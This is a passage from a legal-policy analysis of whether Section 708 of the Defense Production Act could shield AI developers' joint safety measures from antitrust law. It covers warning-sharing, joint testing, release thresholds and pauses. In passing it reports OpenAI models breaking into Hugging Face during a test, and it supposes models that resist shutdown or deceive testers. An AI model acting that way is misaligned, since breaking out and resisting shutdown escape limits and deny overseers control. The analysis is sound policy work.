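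If officials can stop a dangerous model by dealing with its developer alone, as they did when they made Anthropic suspend access to one, they will find it harder to explain why all the developers need to agree to stop. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is also considering whether to give the Accord legal force. A binding rule could make an agreement unnecessary. But the Attorney General could fairly reply that an unwritten regulation is not yet a reasonable alternative, and the word "reasonably" in Section 708 supports that reply.

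With all this in mind, a finding in favor of a short, shared delay might read:

Government testing examines one company's model at a time, and audits under the Accord examine each company's own controls, so neither assures a developer that its rivals will also wait. A shorter delay, or an exchange of warnings with no delay, would leave hospitals and utilities exposed because they would not have time to install patches.

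The best evidence for this would be a record of milder measures that officials had tried and found inadequate. Officials might show that a developer ended its 30 days of government access and released a model while utilities were still installing patches, or that one company discovered a danger and its lawyers stopped it from warning the others. Data on how long hospitals take to install patches would help justify the length of the delay. Without such evidence, the Attorney General would be relying mostly on the companies' word that they need to cooperate more closely, a claim antitrust enforcers are trained to doubt.

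### How strictly the Justice Department applies the test

The nuclear consortium's approvals suggest that the test is less demanding in practice than it looks. Gail Slater, then the antitrust chief, approved the agreement in December 2025, and Omeed Assefi, her acting successor, approved a revised version in April 2026. In two nearly identical notices, the Justice Department repeated the statutory test and stated that the agreement passed it, but did not name any alternative it had considered or explain why it would not work. One obvious alternative was for the Energy Department to sign separate contracts with individual fuel companies. The letters behind the notices may contain more reasoning, but the finding is all that Section 708 expressly requires the Attorney General to publish.

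An Attorney General who wanted an AI agreement could presumably publish an equally short notice, but that would be risky. A plaintiff would probably challenge it in court, and the existing cooperation among AI developers would provide ample evidence against it. The nuclear companies were trying to increase the supply of something the government wanted, so few people had reason to ask whether a less restrictive arrangement would have been enough. An agreement to pause AI development would get much closer attention.

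Developers would also have to repeat this process. In April the Justice Department (2026) published a separate finding for the nuclear consortium's plans of action, which set out how participants will carry out the agreement. The revised agreement needed a new finding only four months after the first. AI developers would want to change their tests and thresholds often as models improve. They could reduce the delay if the agreement let a named official update the technical details, but a significant change, such as adding a pause to a testing program, would almost certainly need new findings.

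To renew an agreement or plan of action after five years, officials must repeat the certification and the competition finding. They might prefer a shorter term for AI, because a finding based on what models could do in 2026 might be badly out of date by 2028. Section 708 does not prevent a shorter term, and a pause that ended after a few months would be easier to defend as the option least harmful to competition.

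### Where the responsible officials stand

President Trump's view matters most, since he could make the threat finding himself and the Attorney General works for him. He has shown no interest in a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Given that position, he would have trouble signing a finding that AI development in general threatens the national defense. He could more easily sign one about a specific danger, such as attacks on hospitals, because his June order already treats AI-assisted hacking as a problem for the government.

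On 15 September, a few days after Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, called this the first public indication of how the administration viewed the idea. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, described the remark as a personal opinion and added that Trump would set federal AI policy. The FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers and safety, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). Ferguson is therefore not indifferent to the risks of AI, but he seems to prefer investigating the companies to letting them cooperate.

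Ferguson's suspicion applies less well to Section 708 than to the waiver Amodei wanted, because the FTC chair or a delegate would be present while companies drafted the agreement. Their presence might reassure Ferguson about secret deals, but it would not address the concern that large companies want rules that keep smaller ones out.

The administration expressed the same worry in October, when Law360 reported that it had called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors. The remark was about a broad exemption, so it does not rule out a narrow agreement to share warnings about hackers. But it suggests that officials would look for a commercial motive in any agreement that delayed new products.

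Assefi sounded more open in April, months before Amodei's request. He told a Semafor conference that he was willing to consider "creative solutions" and that enforcers should not be afraid to explore "nuanced new approaches to a new problem". He also said his division's core mission was to crack down on unlawful collaboration and promote competition. Asked about the reported cooperation against Chinese copying, he declined to discuss it and said only that his division monitored the AI industry.

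The next day, Assefi signed the finding for the revised nuclear agreement. Announcing the approval, he called the Defense Production Act "a powerful tool" for defense and preparedness, according to the Justice Department. He was clearly willing to use Section 708 when the President had ordered its use and the companies were promising more fuel. By early December, no senior official appeared to have publicly supported using Section 708 for AI safety.

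## Which AI safety plans would qualify?

Developers could probably use Section 708 to warn one another about misuse and to test one another's models for hacking and weapons risks. A shared release threshold or a pause might qualify if it dealt with a specific danger and had a definite end. An open-ended slowdown of self-improving AI almost certainly would not. Every plan that holds something back faces the objection that the Act is about supplying the nation and a pause cuts supply.

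### The supply objection

A lot of evidence supports the objection. Congress wrote in the Act's long title that it meant to "facilitate the production of goods and services necessary for the national security". The heading of Section 708 in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* refers to agreements "for preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply". The FTC, which helps monitor these agreements, describes them as "aimed at solving production and distribution problems". In the shipping, medical supply and nuclear fuel agreements, companies promised the country more of something, whereas developers who agree to pause would be promising less.

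The wording of Section 708's antitrust defense probably doesn't exclude pauses, though an opponent could argue that it does. Until 1991, the defense protected "any act or omission to act" under an agreement. Congress then rewrote it to cover "any action taken", and pausing is an omission. But signing an agreement is an action, and the agreement is what a Sherman Act plaintiff attacks. Another paragraph of Section 708 also still refers to "any act or omission" when it explains how officials can end the protection. Careful drafters would still give companies things to do during a pause, such as testing the model and reporting the results.

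Supporters can fairly reply that the heading mentions preparedness programs as well as supply, and that it seems to be the work of the Code's editors, since Section 708 has no heading in the Act itself. The heading is also out of date. Until 2009, the text authorized agreements to help defend the country through preparedness programs and through expanding supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand". That year, Congress deleted the language about preparedness programs and supply, leaving only "national defense", and titled the amendment "Voluntary agreements and plans of action for national defense". FEMA's rules, which date from 1981, still repeat the deleted language, which is why they seem to require more than the statute does.

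Opponents can answer that Congress was widening the definition of national defense in the same law and may have only wanted Section 708 to match, without considering agreements to hold products back. They may well be right, but officials have to apply the statute's text, and the wording Congress left is broader than what it removed.

Companies have also used Section 708 for restraint. In March 1951, during the Korean War, banks, insurers and investment firms started the Voluntary Credit Restraint Program, in which they refused or postponed loans that the country did not need. Oliver S. Powell, a Federal Reserve governor who chaired the program's national committee, told Congress that the lenders wanted to help fight inflation but feared breaking antitrust law (*Statement of Oliver S. Powell*, 1952). Regional committees gave opinions on doubtful cases and found that $456 million of proposed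 loans and securities did not fit the program. Powell thought collusion unlikely in a scheme that called for "the turning down of profitable business", but Federal Reserve officials attended the meetings and the public could inspect the minutes. Papers from Sproul (1951), the president of the New York Fed, confirm that the committee worked under Section 708.

In 1952 Congress barred officials from approving credit agreements under Section 708 after June of that year, and it lifted the bar in 1969. Congress probably would not have needed the bar unless the section covered this kind of restraint.

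The precedent has limits, partly because the Act in 1951 had a title on credit controls, which Congress later let expire, and a looser definition of national defense. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original Section 708 also gave the President sweeping power to immunize companies, which Congress replaced with a litigation defense in 1975. More importantly, a bank that turned down a nonessential loan had more money to lend to a defense factory. The Act's ban on hoarding scarce materials similarly leaves more for everyone else. Pausing an AI model has a comparable benefit only if somebody uses the time or computing power it frees.

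Restraint therefore serves preparedness when defenders use the time or other resources it frees. The reply is stronger than the objection if hospitals patch their software during a delay, but weaker if the plan is only to delay.

### Sharing information on cyber and biological misuse

Under this plan, developers would tell one another about hackers who misuse their models, tricks that get past safeguards, and users who seem to be trying to make a pathogen. Warnings about hacking fit critical infrastructure protection if the agreement focuses on attacks that could reach important systems. Warnings about pathogens fit homeland security. The supply objection barely applies, because the companies would be sharing information and not withholding any product.

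The Attorney General might still ask why developers need an agreement. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing arrangement among its members in March 2025, though Felstead found few public details about how it works. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, while it remains in force, already protects warnings about threats to information systems. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon may not threaten any such system, so an agreement under Section 708 would add the most protection for warnings about biological threats.

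Meeting rules could delay urgent warnings between developers. Under FEMA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the sponsoring agency must call or approve every meeting in advance, and a federal employee must attend. The rules make an exception when one company meets the agency only to exchange information, provided that the Attorney General, the FTC chair and FEMA promptly get a copy. Developers could therefore send urgent warnings to the agency, but it would have to pass them on to the others quickly.

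This plan would very probably qualify, and its biological half has the better claim to need Section 708.

### Joint testing of unreleased models

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's released models. Under this plan, developers would test each other's models before release, when a company can still fix a model or withhold it. Which part of the definition applies depends on what the tests measure. Tests for hacking ability fit infrastructure protection, and tests for help with pathogens fit homeland security. Tests for deception would usually have to support a federal preparedness program to qualify, unless the model was going to help run infrastructure such as a water system.

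The supply objection is weak here too, because testing is a service and a safer model is a better product. The harder problem is that the government's 30-day access program and the auditors under the White House Accord can check a model without showing it to a rival. Felstead warns that a competitor with access to an unreleased model might infer market-sensitive information from it. Joint research ventures also already have some protection under the 1993 research law.

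Developers could answer that rivals' tests may catch problems that a company's own tests and auditors miss. They could also change the plan so that rivals have no access to each other's models. Each developer would give its tests to a government evaluator, who would run them on everyone's models and share only the safety results. The Attorney General would then struggle to name an arrangement that used the same tests but did less harm to competition. With that change, joint testing for hacking and biological risks would probably qualify. It is doubtful that testing for deception alone would qualify without a preparedness program.

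### A common release threshold

Under this plan, developers agree not to release any model that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. The agreement to hold back hacking models until others patch their software is one version, and it has a strong link to critical infrastructure. A threshold for help with pathogens would rely on the homeland security part of the definition.

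Many thresholds would delay a model's release with no clear end. The model doesn't become less capable during the delay, so the agreement has to state what would allow its release: a patch, a safeguard that passes a test, or a date. Without one of these, the developers have permanently banned a class of products, and the Attorney General could easily identify a less restrictive alternative.

A release threshold is less restrictive than a pause, because developers can keep training the model and using it inside the company. For the same reason, it does little to prevent loss of control. A rule about release would not have stopped the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. Officials should justify a threshold by the harm outsiders could do with a model.

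The supply objection is weaker if trusted defenders can use the model while the public temporarily lacks access, because the country's hospitals and utilities still get help. It is stronger if the threshold only identifies models as "too capable". A threshold tied to a named danger, with clear conditions for lifting the restriction, would more likely than not qualify, but a general threshold probably would not.

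### A pause triggered by evaluations

Alaga and Schuett's scheme goes further because it can stop training as well as release. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
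3. The other developers learn of the failure. They also stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, and developers would need no antitrust defense for two of them. In one, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under only public pressure. OpenAI did something similar on its own after the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman said had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the other, a law or regulation requires the pause. Section 708's antitrust defense matters for the remaining two, in which developers commit to pause by contract,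 either with one another or separately with a shared auditor.

The shared auditor is easier to defend under ordinary antitrust law, but the Section 708 defense requires active government supervision. The companies might lose that defense if a private auditor could start a pause with no official involved. They would do better to have the auditor report the result and let a named official decide whether to pause. That would also settle one of the points Anthropic thought a credible pause must specify, which Felstead quotes as "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

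The scheme covers dangerous capabilities in general, so no single part of the definition fits all of it. A failed hacking test points to infrastructure protection, and a failed pathogen test points to homeland security. A pause triggered by a model that resists being switched off would have to rely on emergency preparedness, and so probably on a FEMA program. Drafters should list the tests that can trigger a pause and give the legal basis for each.

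Step three is the hardest part of the scheme to defend, because it stops developers whose own models have not failed a test. The Attorney General would ask why they can't test their similar models and hold back only the ones that fail. The developers could answer by limiting the stop to perhaps two weeks, while everyone runs the same test. The full limit on publishing is also hard to justify, because software makers and public health officials may need the research. Developers could share it with them privately.

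Another difficulty is that FEMA's rules let any participant leave an agreement by giving the sponsor written notice. A contractual penalty for a developer that left would conflict with that right, so the rules would void it. The pause would therefore bind companies less firmly than Alaga and Schuett intended, though an agency that wrote its own rules might be able to require a longer notice period.

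The arguments on supply are fairly evenly matched. Step four gives supporters a good reply, because the pause gives time to study the danger and prepare for it. That reply is convincing if others can use the time to patch software or improve screening for dangerous pathogens, but less so if the developers have stopped training and nobody knows what precaution would be enough. As designed, the scheme would probably fail. A version limited to hacking and pathogens, with quick retesting of other companies' models, has roughly an even chance of passing.

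### An open-ended slowdown of AI that improves itself

Developers already use AI to help build AI. Felstead quotes Anthropic's institute, which worries about a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Each model might then produce a better one before people had finished checking the last. In this plan, the leading developers agree to slow that process for as long as it seems dangerous.

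Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how far it should go. Amodei would slow the growth of capabilities but calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes that line and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

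Emergency preparedness is the best fit, since a runaway AI system could cause a large-scale accident. But the plan aims to prevent the disaster rather than prepare for it, and it supports no existing federal program. Better test results would help with the threat finding but would not solve either problem. This is the only one of the five plans for which the definition of national defense is the main obstacle.

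The supply objection is also strongest against a slowdown. The plaintiffs in *Buist* argue that a slowdown makes paid AI subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The government also buys AI, so it would get less for its money. Officials must report to Congress every year on what each agreement has contributed to national defense. For a slowdown, they could report at most that no disaster had happened, which might have been true without the agreement.

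Lifland's plan has almost no chance of qualifying. It depends on an international deal, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland wants, and Section 708 gives American officials no way to hold Chinese developers to a deal. A long slowdown by American companies alone could weaken the country's defense. The administration is also hostile to a broad exemption.

| Plan | Best-fitting part of the definition | Weakest link | Supply objection or reply? | Verdict |
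|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on misuse | Infrastructure protection for hacking; homeland security for pathogens | Developers can already share some of it | Reply, easily | Very probably qualifies |
| Joint testing of unreleased models | Same, depending on the test | Audits and government testing reveal less to rivals | Reply | Probably qualifies for hacking and pathogens |
| Common release threshold | Same, depending on the danger | No clear end | Reply, if defenders use the delay | More likely than not if narrow; otherwise unlikely |
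| Evaluation-triggered pause | Same; emergency preparedness for loss of control | Stops developers whose models have not failed | Close | Even chance if narrow; probably fails as designed |
| Open-ended slowdown | Emergency preparedness | The definition itself | Objection | Almost certainly fails |

### Redrafting the slowdown

Suppose the developers start with this promise:

> We will slow the development of AI that can improve itself until it is safe to go faster.

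The proposal doesn't identify a danger that the Act covers, an event that would start the slowdown, or when the slowdown would end. Drafters could keep the concern about AI self-improvement and change almost everything else.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a useful model, because it limits only the use of a new model to improve later ones and leaves the company free to sell it. A version for Section 708 might read:

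> This limit applies to any model that breaks into outside computers during testing, or that government tests show could break into the control systems of power or water utilities. Once the Secretary of Commerce confirms the result, the developer will not use the model to research more capable models for up to 60 days. Other participants will test their similar models within 14 days and apply the same limit to any that fail. While the limit is in effect, affected developers will strengthen the barriers around their models, give government testers access, and help utilities fix the flaws that the models can exploit. The limit ends early if the new barriers pass the government's tests.

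Naming the risk puts the plan under infrastructure protection instead of emergency preparedness, so it doesn't need a FEMA program. Officials would still have to show that a model doing research inside a company could reach a utility's systems. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that it could.

The trigger helps officials support the threat finding, because they can point to something a model has done or can do now. It also spares developers whose models pass the test.

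The time limit gives the Attorney General something specific to judge. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days. Officials would need evidence that Anthropic's 14 days are not enough to build and test better barriers.

The new version is also much stronger on supply. Developers can still sell the model and do research with older ones, and the utilities get help they would not otherwise have had.

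Officials would still have to show that rivals were unlikely to copy Anthropic's waiting period on their own, or would not wait long enough. If officials could show this, the redrafted plan would have about the same chance of qualifying as the narrow version of the pause.

Many supporters of a slowdown would think this version had lost its point. A model that deceived its testers but was bad at hacking would not trigger the limit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six full limits of 60 days would total about a year, whereas Lifland wants many years. The developers could try to make up the difference by triggering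 the limit for every new model. But the Attorney General can end an agreement at any time, and might do so if a series of short limits began to look like the original slowdown.

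## Would a court accept a broad reading?

No court appears to have interpreted Section 708's antitrust defense or decided how far the Act's current definition of national defense extends. *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020) and *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) both explain the defense in detail, but neither cites a decision interpreting it. A judge would have to work from the text and from rulings on other laws. On that basis, a judge would probably accept a reading broad enough to cover an agreement that keeps hacking tools away from people who attack hospitals, but would probably reject one that covers every serious AI danger.

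### How the question would reach a judge

The question would most likely reach a court through an antitrust suit. If officials approved a pause, customers could sue the developers, much as the plaintiffs in *Buist* have done. The developers could raise Section 708 as a defense, and the customers could reply that it doesn't apply because the agreement to pause has nothing to do with national defense.

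The developers would have to prove their defense, which makes early dismissal less likely. A judge can dismiss a weak complaint at the start, but a defense that depends on facts usually has to wait until the two sides have exchanged evidence. If they disagreed only about what "national defense" means, the judge might be able to settle it sooner from the published agreement.

Section 708 protects companies that carry out an agreement "approved in accordance with this section". The developers would argue that their agreement meets this condition because officials made and published the required findings, and that no company can second-guess a finding based on classified tests. The customers would argue that officials can't use Section 708 to approve something it doesn't cover. The customers have the better argument on the wording. But a judge might be reluctant to expose companies to treble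 damages for trusting the Attorney General, and so might read "national defense" more broadly.

If the approval turned out to be invalid, no other part of the Act would protect the developers from antitrust suits. Under Section 707, companies don't owe damages for complying with a "rule, regulation, or order" under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid, but a voluntary agreement is probably none of those things. In any case, the U.S. Code provides that only Section 708's own defense can protect anyone from an antitrust suit. The developers would have to defend all their past coordination under ordinary antitrust law.

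Plaintiffs might also win without arguing about national defense, by showing that a developer broke the rules for agreements. FEMA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations treat every agreement as containing all the substantive terms the rules require, so a company could break a term that its written agreement omits.

A company outside the agreement could instead sue the government to overturn the approval. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets people ask a court to set aside an agency action that harms them. The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from that law's procedural sections, but the exemption in the U.S. Code does not mention the separate sections on judicial review. The government might respond that Section 708 expressly provides for review only of secret records and closed meetings. That response is fairly weak,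 because courts presume they can review agency decisions unless Congress has clearly ruled out review.

The outside company would also have to show that the approval harmed it. A direct rival might struggle to do this, because a developer usually gains when it keeps working while its competitors pause. A start-up that had built its product around a delayed model would have a better claim.

A threat finding signed by Trump would be harder to challenge than one signed by the Secretary of Commerce, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover the President's own decisions. A challenger could still attack the Attorney General's finding on competition.

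### What judges would leave to officials

Judges would probably accept the government's finding of a threat. Section 708 requires only that conditions "may" pose one, and courts rarely question a President's assessment of danger. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, a 2018 case about limits on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, the Supreme Court declined to examine closely whether the President's national security reasons were persuasive. A judge would be even less confident second-guessing classified tests of an AI model.

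The finding must still have some substance. Congress added the requirement for a finding in 1975, when it tightened Section 708, and a document on that bill from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes it as a requirement to "justify such agreements".

Judges would, however, decide for themselves what "national defense" means. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if it dates from when the law was new and has stayed consistent. They must also respect choices that Congress left to officials.

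Neither qualification helps AI developers much. Officials have long treated hurricanes and pandemics as national defense, but no agency has a settled view that AI safety belongs there. Title I leaves a lot to the President's judgment by letting him allocate materials as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", but section 708 has no such phrase. Under section 708, an official certifies that an agreement is necessary. A judge would probably respect that judgment, but the definition of national defense doesn't depend on what officials consider necessary or appropriate.

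Suppose the Secretary of Commerce approves a pause because a model resisted being switched off. A judge would probably accept the government's evidence about what the model did and how likely that is to happen again. But the judge would decide independently whether preventing such resistance counts as "homeland security", because that is a question about what the statute means. Congress's examples of homeland security all concern terrorism, so the government would probably lose on that point and need to rely on another part of the definition.

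Whether a 60-day delay would "help provide for" national defense is a question of both law and fact. A judge would have to decide what the phrase means and what hospitals would do with the 60 days. Courts would defer to officials most on the factual question, so officials would do well to write an agreement whose legal basis is obvious, leaving only the evidence open to dispute.

### The tariff ruling

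In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of another national security law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" imports during an emergency. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then used the law to impose tariffs. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* held, by six votes to three, that the law does not authorize tariffs.

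The Court resolved the case by asking what Congress had authorized, without deciding whether the emergencies were real. There was some reason to doubt that they were, since The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that Trump in practice used the tariffs to pressure other countries over foreign policy. The government maintained that courts could not review the declarations. A judge considering an AI agreement could also focus on what Congress authorized, accepting that a model is dangerous but still finding that Section 708 doesn't apply.

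Lower courts must follow the part of the opinion that six justices joined, which is about ordinary meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the Court read "regulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "investigate" and "prohibit", none of which involves raising revenue. The government argued that a President who can ban imports must also be able to take milder steps, like taxing them. The Court replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree".

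Opponents of an AI pause could use both arguments. They could say that the Act's reference to homeland security should be read in light of its examples, which would leave out a runaway model, and that permission to coordinate supply doesn't include permission to withhold it. Developers would answer the second argument with the Korean War credit program, in which lenders agreed under Section 708 to hold back on lending. The government had no comparable history to cite in the tariff case, because no President had used the 1977 law for tariffs before 2025.

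### Is an AI agreement a "major question"?

In a part of his opinion joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, Chief Justice Roberts also rejected the tariffs under the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, officials need clear permission from Congress before they use a statute for something of enormous economic or political importance. The Court is especially suspicious when officials find a sweeping new power in an old law. It had already used the doctrine to stop a $430 billion cancellation of student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

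Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the tariff case. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the 1977 law clearly allowed tariffs. That left only three votes for applying the major questions doctrine, but its support on the Court is wider. All three dissenters had joined the student debt decision, which used the doctrine, so a majority of the current Court has been willing to use it in a domestic case.

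An opponent of a broad AI agreement could point out that frontier AI is a very large industry, that the Act dates from 1950, and that officials have never used Section 708 to slow a technology. Calling the agreement an emergency measure would not help the government much, because Roberts wrote that emergency statutes get no exemption from the doctrine. Kavanaugh would treat foreign affairs differently. Roberts rejected that argument for tariffs and left open how it might apply to other powers, but the government would struggle to present an agreement among American companies about products they sell at home as foreign affairs.

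The developers would have a better reply than the government had in the tariff case. Congress plainly intended Section 708 to let officials give competitors an antitrust defense, so the developers wouldn't have to infer that power from a vague verb. Roberts also contrasted the unlimited tariff power the government claimed with other tariff laws, in which Congress had set caps and time limits and required investigations. Section 708 resembles those laws because it requires public notice, supervision, a finding on competition and a new approval every five years.

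How much the doctrine matters would therefore depend on the agreement. A judge probably wouldn't see a major question in a program for sharing warnings about hackers. An open-ended slowdown of the whole industry is much closer to the student debt case, and a judge would want words in the Act that clearly permit it.

### How courts read antitrust exemptions

Courts also read exemptions from antitrust law narrowly. *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979) concerned a law that partly exempts "the business of insurance". An insurer had made deals with pharmacies that lowered what it paid for policyholders' drugs, and pharmacies outside the deals sued. The Supreme Court held that the deals were not the business of insurance, even though they saved the insurer money. A court could likewise rule against developers if their agreement helped national defense only indirectly.

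The history of Section 708 gives plaintiffs more support. Toto and colleagues report that the government approved 30 agreements within a year of the original Act, including some among makers of tanks and artillery shells. When Congress reduced the original immunity to a defense in 1975, senators insisted in a report on language that "limits and narrows" any exemption. Companies using the defense had to prove they had acted in good faith.

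Congress later changed the law in the companies' favor. In 1969 it removed a provision that restricted the antitrust exemption to agreements on military equipment bought by the Defense Department. That removal is evidence against reading a military limit back into Section 708. In 1991 Congress also dropped the good faith requirement, which a House report called "vague and unreasonably difficult".

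The companies could also point out that the Act has a single definition of national defense. If a judge narrowed it to protect competition, the narrower definition would also limit the President's power to order ventilators in a pandemic or repairs after a hurricane. A cautious judge would probably avoid that result by leaving the definition alone and ruling against the companies because their agreement did too little to "help provide for" national defense.

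A narrow reading could also cause problems in other parts of Section 708. The defense is unavailable if a company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws", and every pause deliberately limits output. If limiting output were enough to prove that purpose, the defense could never protect a pause. Toto and colleagues suggest that the exception covers only actions taken solely to break antitrust law that also fall outside the approved agreement. This seems right, because a broader exception would defeat the purpose of approving agreements that restrict competition.

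Plaintiffs could also try to avoid the defense by suing under state consumer protection laws. Section 708 covers state laws "similar" to federal antitrust law. Toto and colleagues think this category should include consumer claims that merely stand in for antitrust claims. The Congressional Research Service is doubtful, because Section 708's definition of antitrust laws leaves out unfair or deceptive practices. The Service also notes that one court let antitrust and consumer protection claims proceed together in a case about generic drug prices.

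### An older, more generous decision

Judges have sometimes been flexible about how officials use the Act. In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), an airline sued a manufacturer for delivering its aircraft late during the Vietnam War. The contract excused delays caused by government priorities, and the manufacturer blamed military orders that officials had pressed it, often informally, to fill first. The Fifth Circuit overturned the airline's award of damages and accepted that officials could use the Act's priority power without issuing a formal order each time.

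The decision helps AI developers only a little. Nobody doubted that aircraft for the Vietnam War were for national defense, so the court had no reason to consider the term's limits. The case also concerned excusing late delivery under a contract, not exempting competitors from antitrust law. Section 708 requires much stricter formalities than the priority power did in that case, so a developer that relied on an official's informal encouragement to pause would almost certainly have no defense.

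### Biden's reporting order

The government has twice used the Act on AI developers, though neither time under Section 708. The first time was in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on their training runs and safety tests, who held their models' weights, and how they protected those weights. According to Bullock and colleagues, the Commerce Department was requiring reports by late January 2024.

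Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether Biden's order was lawful. Bullock and colleagues rejected their arguments about production and emergencies, but were more troubled by how unusual the order was. The government had mostly used Section 705, the Act's information-gathering power, for one-time surveys of particular industries, whereas Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". They also quoted President George H. W. Bush, who warned in 1992 that using Section 705 for peacetime surveys of industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

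Ball and Frazier later made a related objection. They describe Title VII, which contains both Section 705 and Section 708, as a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help officials administer the Act, and they think using it to govern frontier models goes against that modest role. The objection is weaker against Section 708. Congress wrote that section to let competitors cooperate, and Ball and Frazier themselves list this among Title VII's powers.

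Nobody had sued over the order by July 2024, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, apparently before any court had ruled on it. The order shows that one administration's lawyers were willing to treat information about frontier AI as relevant to national defense without tying it to a particular weapon or power grid. That broad view is weak support for an agreement under Section 708, because Section 705 lets the President gather whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, a much looser test than Section 708's.

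The order also dealt with each company separately. It neither allowed rivals to coordinate nor removed any of their customers' legal claims, so even a ruling upholding it would have left the main questions about Section 708 open.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to invoke a much stronger part of the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude without the company's contractual limits, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

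In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I. Its priority power covers products that a company already sells. Title I also lets the President allocate a company's services and make it accept a contract. But officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it.

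Whether these powers applied depended on what the Pentagon was asking for. If it wanted the same model on different terms, it could cite the President's authority to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that its limits were part of the service, so Claude without them was a product it did not sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government, but Bullock, whom he quotes, did not consider either side's argument "a slam dunk".

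The government would have had a weaker position if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, argues that if Congress meant to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily make, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine also supports reading the law cautiously, and that forced retraining would raise an unsettled free speech question.

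Anthropic did not give way, and the government did not carry out its threat to use the Act. Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, so the litigation did not test the Act. Rozenshtein had already observed that it was hard to call a company a supply-chain risk while claiming its technology was essential to national defense.

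The dispute supports a broad reading in one respect, because the legal argument was about what the government could demand, not whether AI could serve national defense at all. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order had made it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't reach AI. But the Pentagon wanted the model for military use, which is close to the core of the definition. It had no need to raise the separate question of whether "national defense" also covers protecting civilians from a model. Hegseth was also trying to remove a developer's restrictions, whereas a pause would add to them.

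A threat that never became an order sets no legal precedent, and Title I would be a poor guide to Section 708 even if a court had ruled. Title I lets the government override a company's refusal, while companies join a Section 708 agreement by choice, so the concern about forcing a business to do something new mostly does not apply. But an approved agreement could still deprive customers of an antitrust claim without their consent, and a judge could reasonably apply Baker's demand for clear language to protect those customers.

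## What would an agreement do to competition and to developers left outside it?

An approved agreement could leave customers with no antitrust claim if it harmed them. The Mercatus Center suggested that the antitrust agencies look for four harms when rivals collaborate: restricted output, coordinated prices, exclusion and suppressed innovation. A program for sharing warnings about hackers need not cause any of these. A shared delay restricts output by design and could also cause the other three, depending on what members learn about one another and who writes the tests.

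### How a release delay could pay

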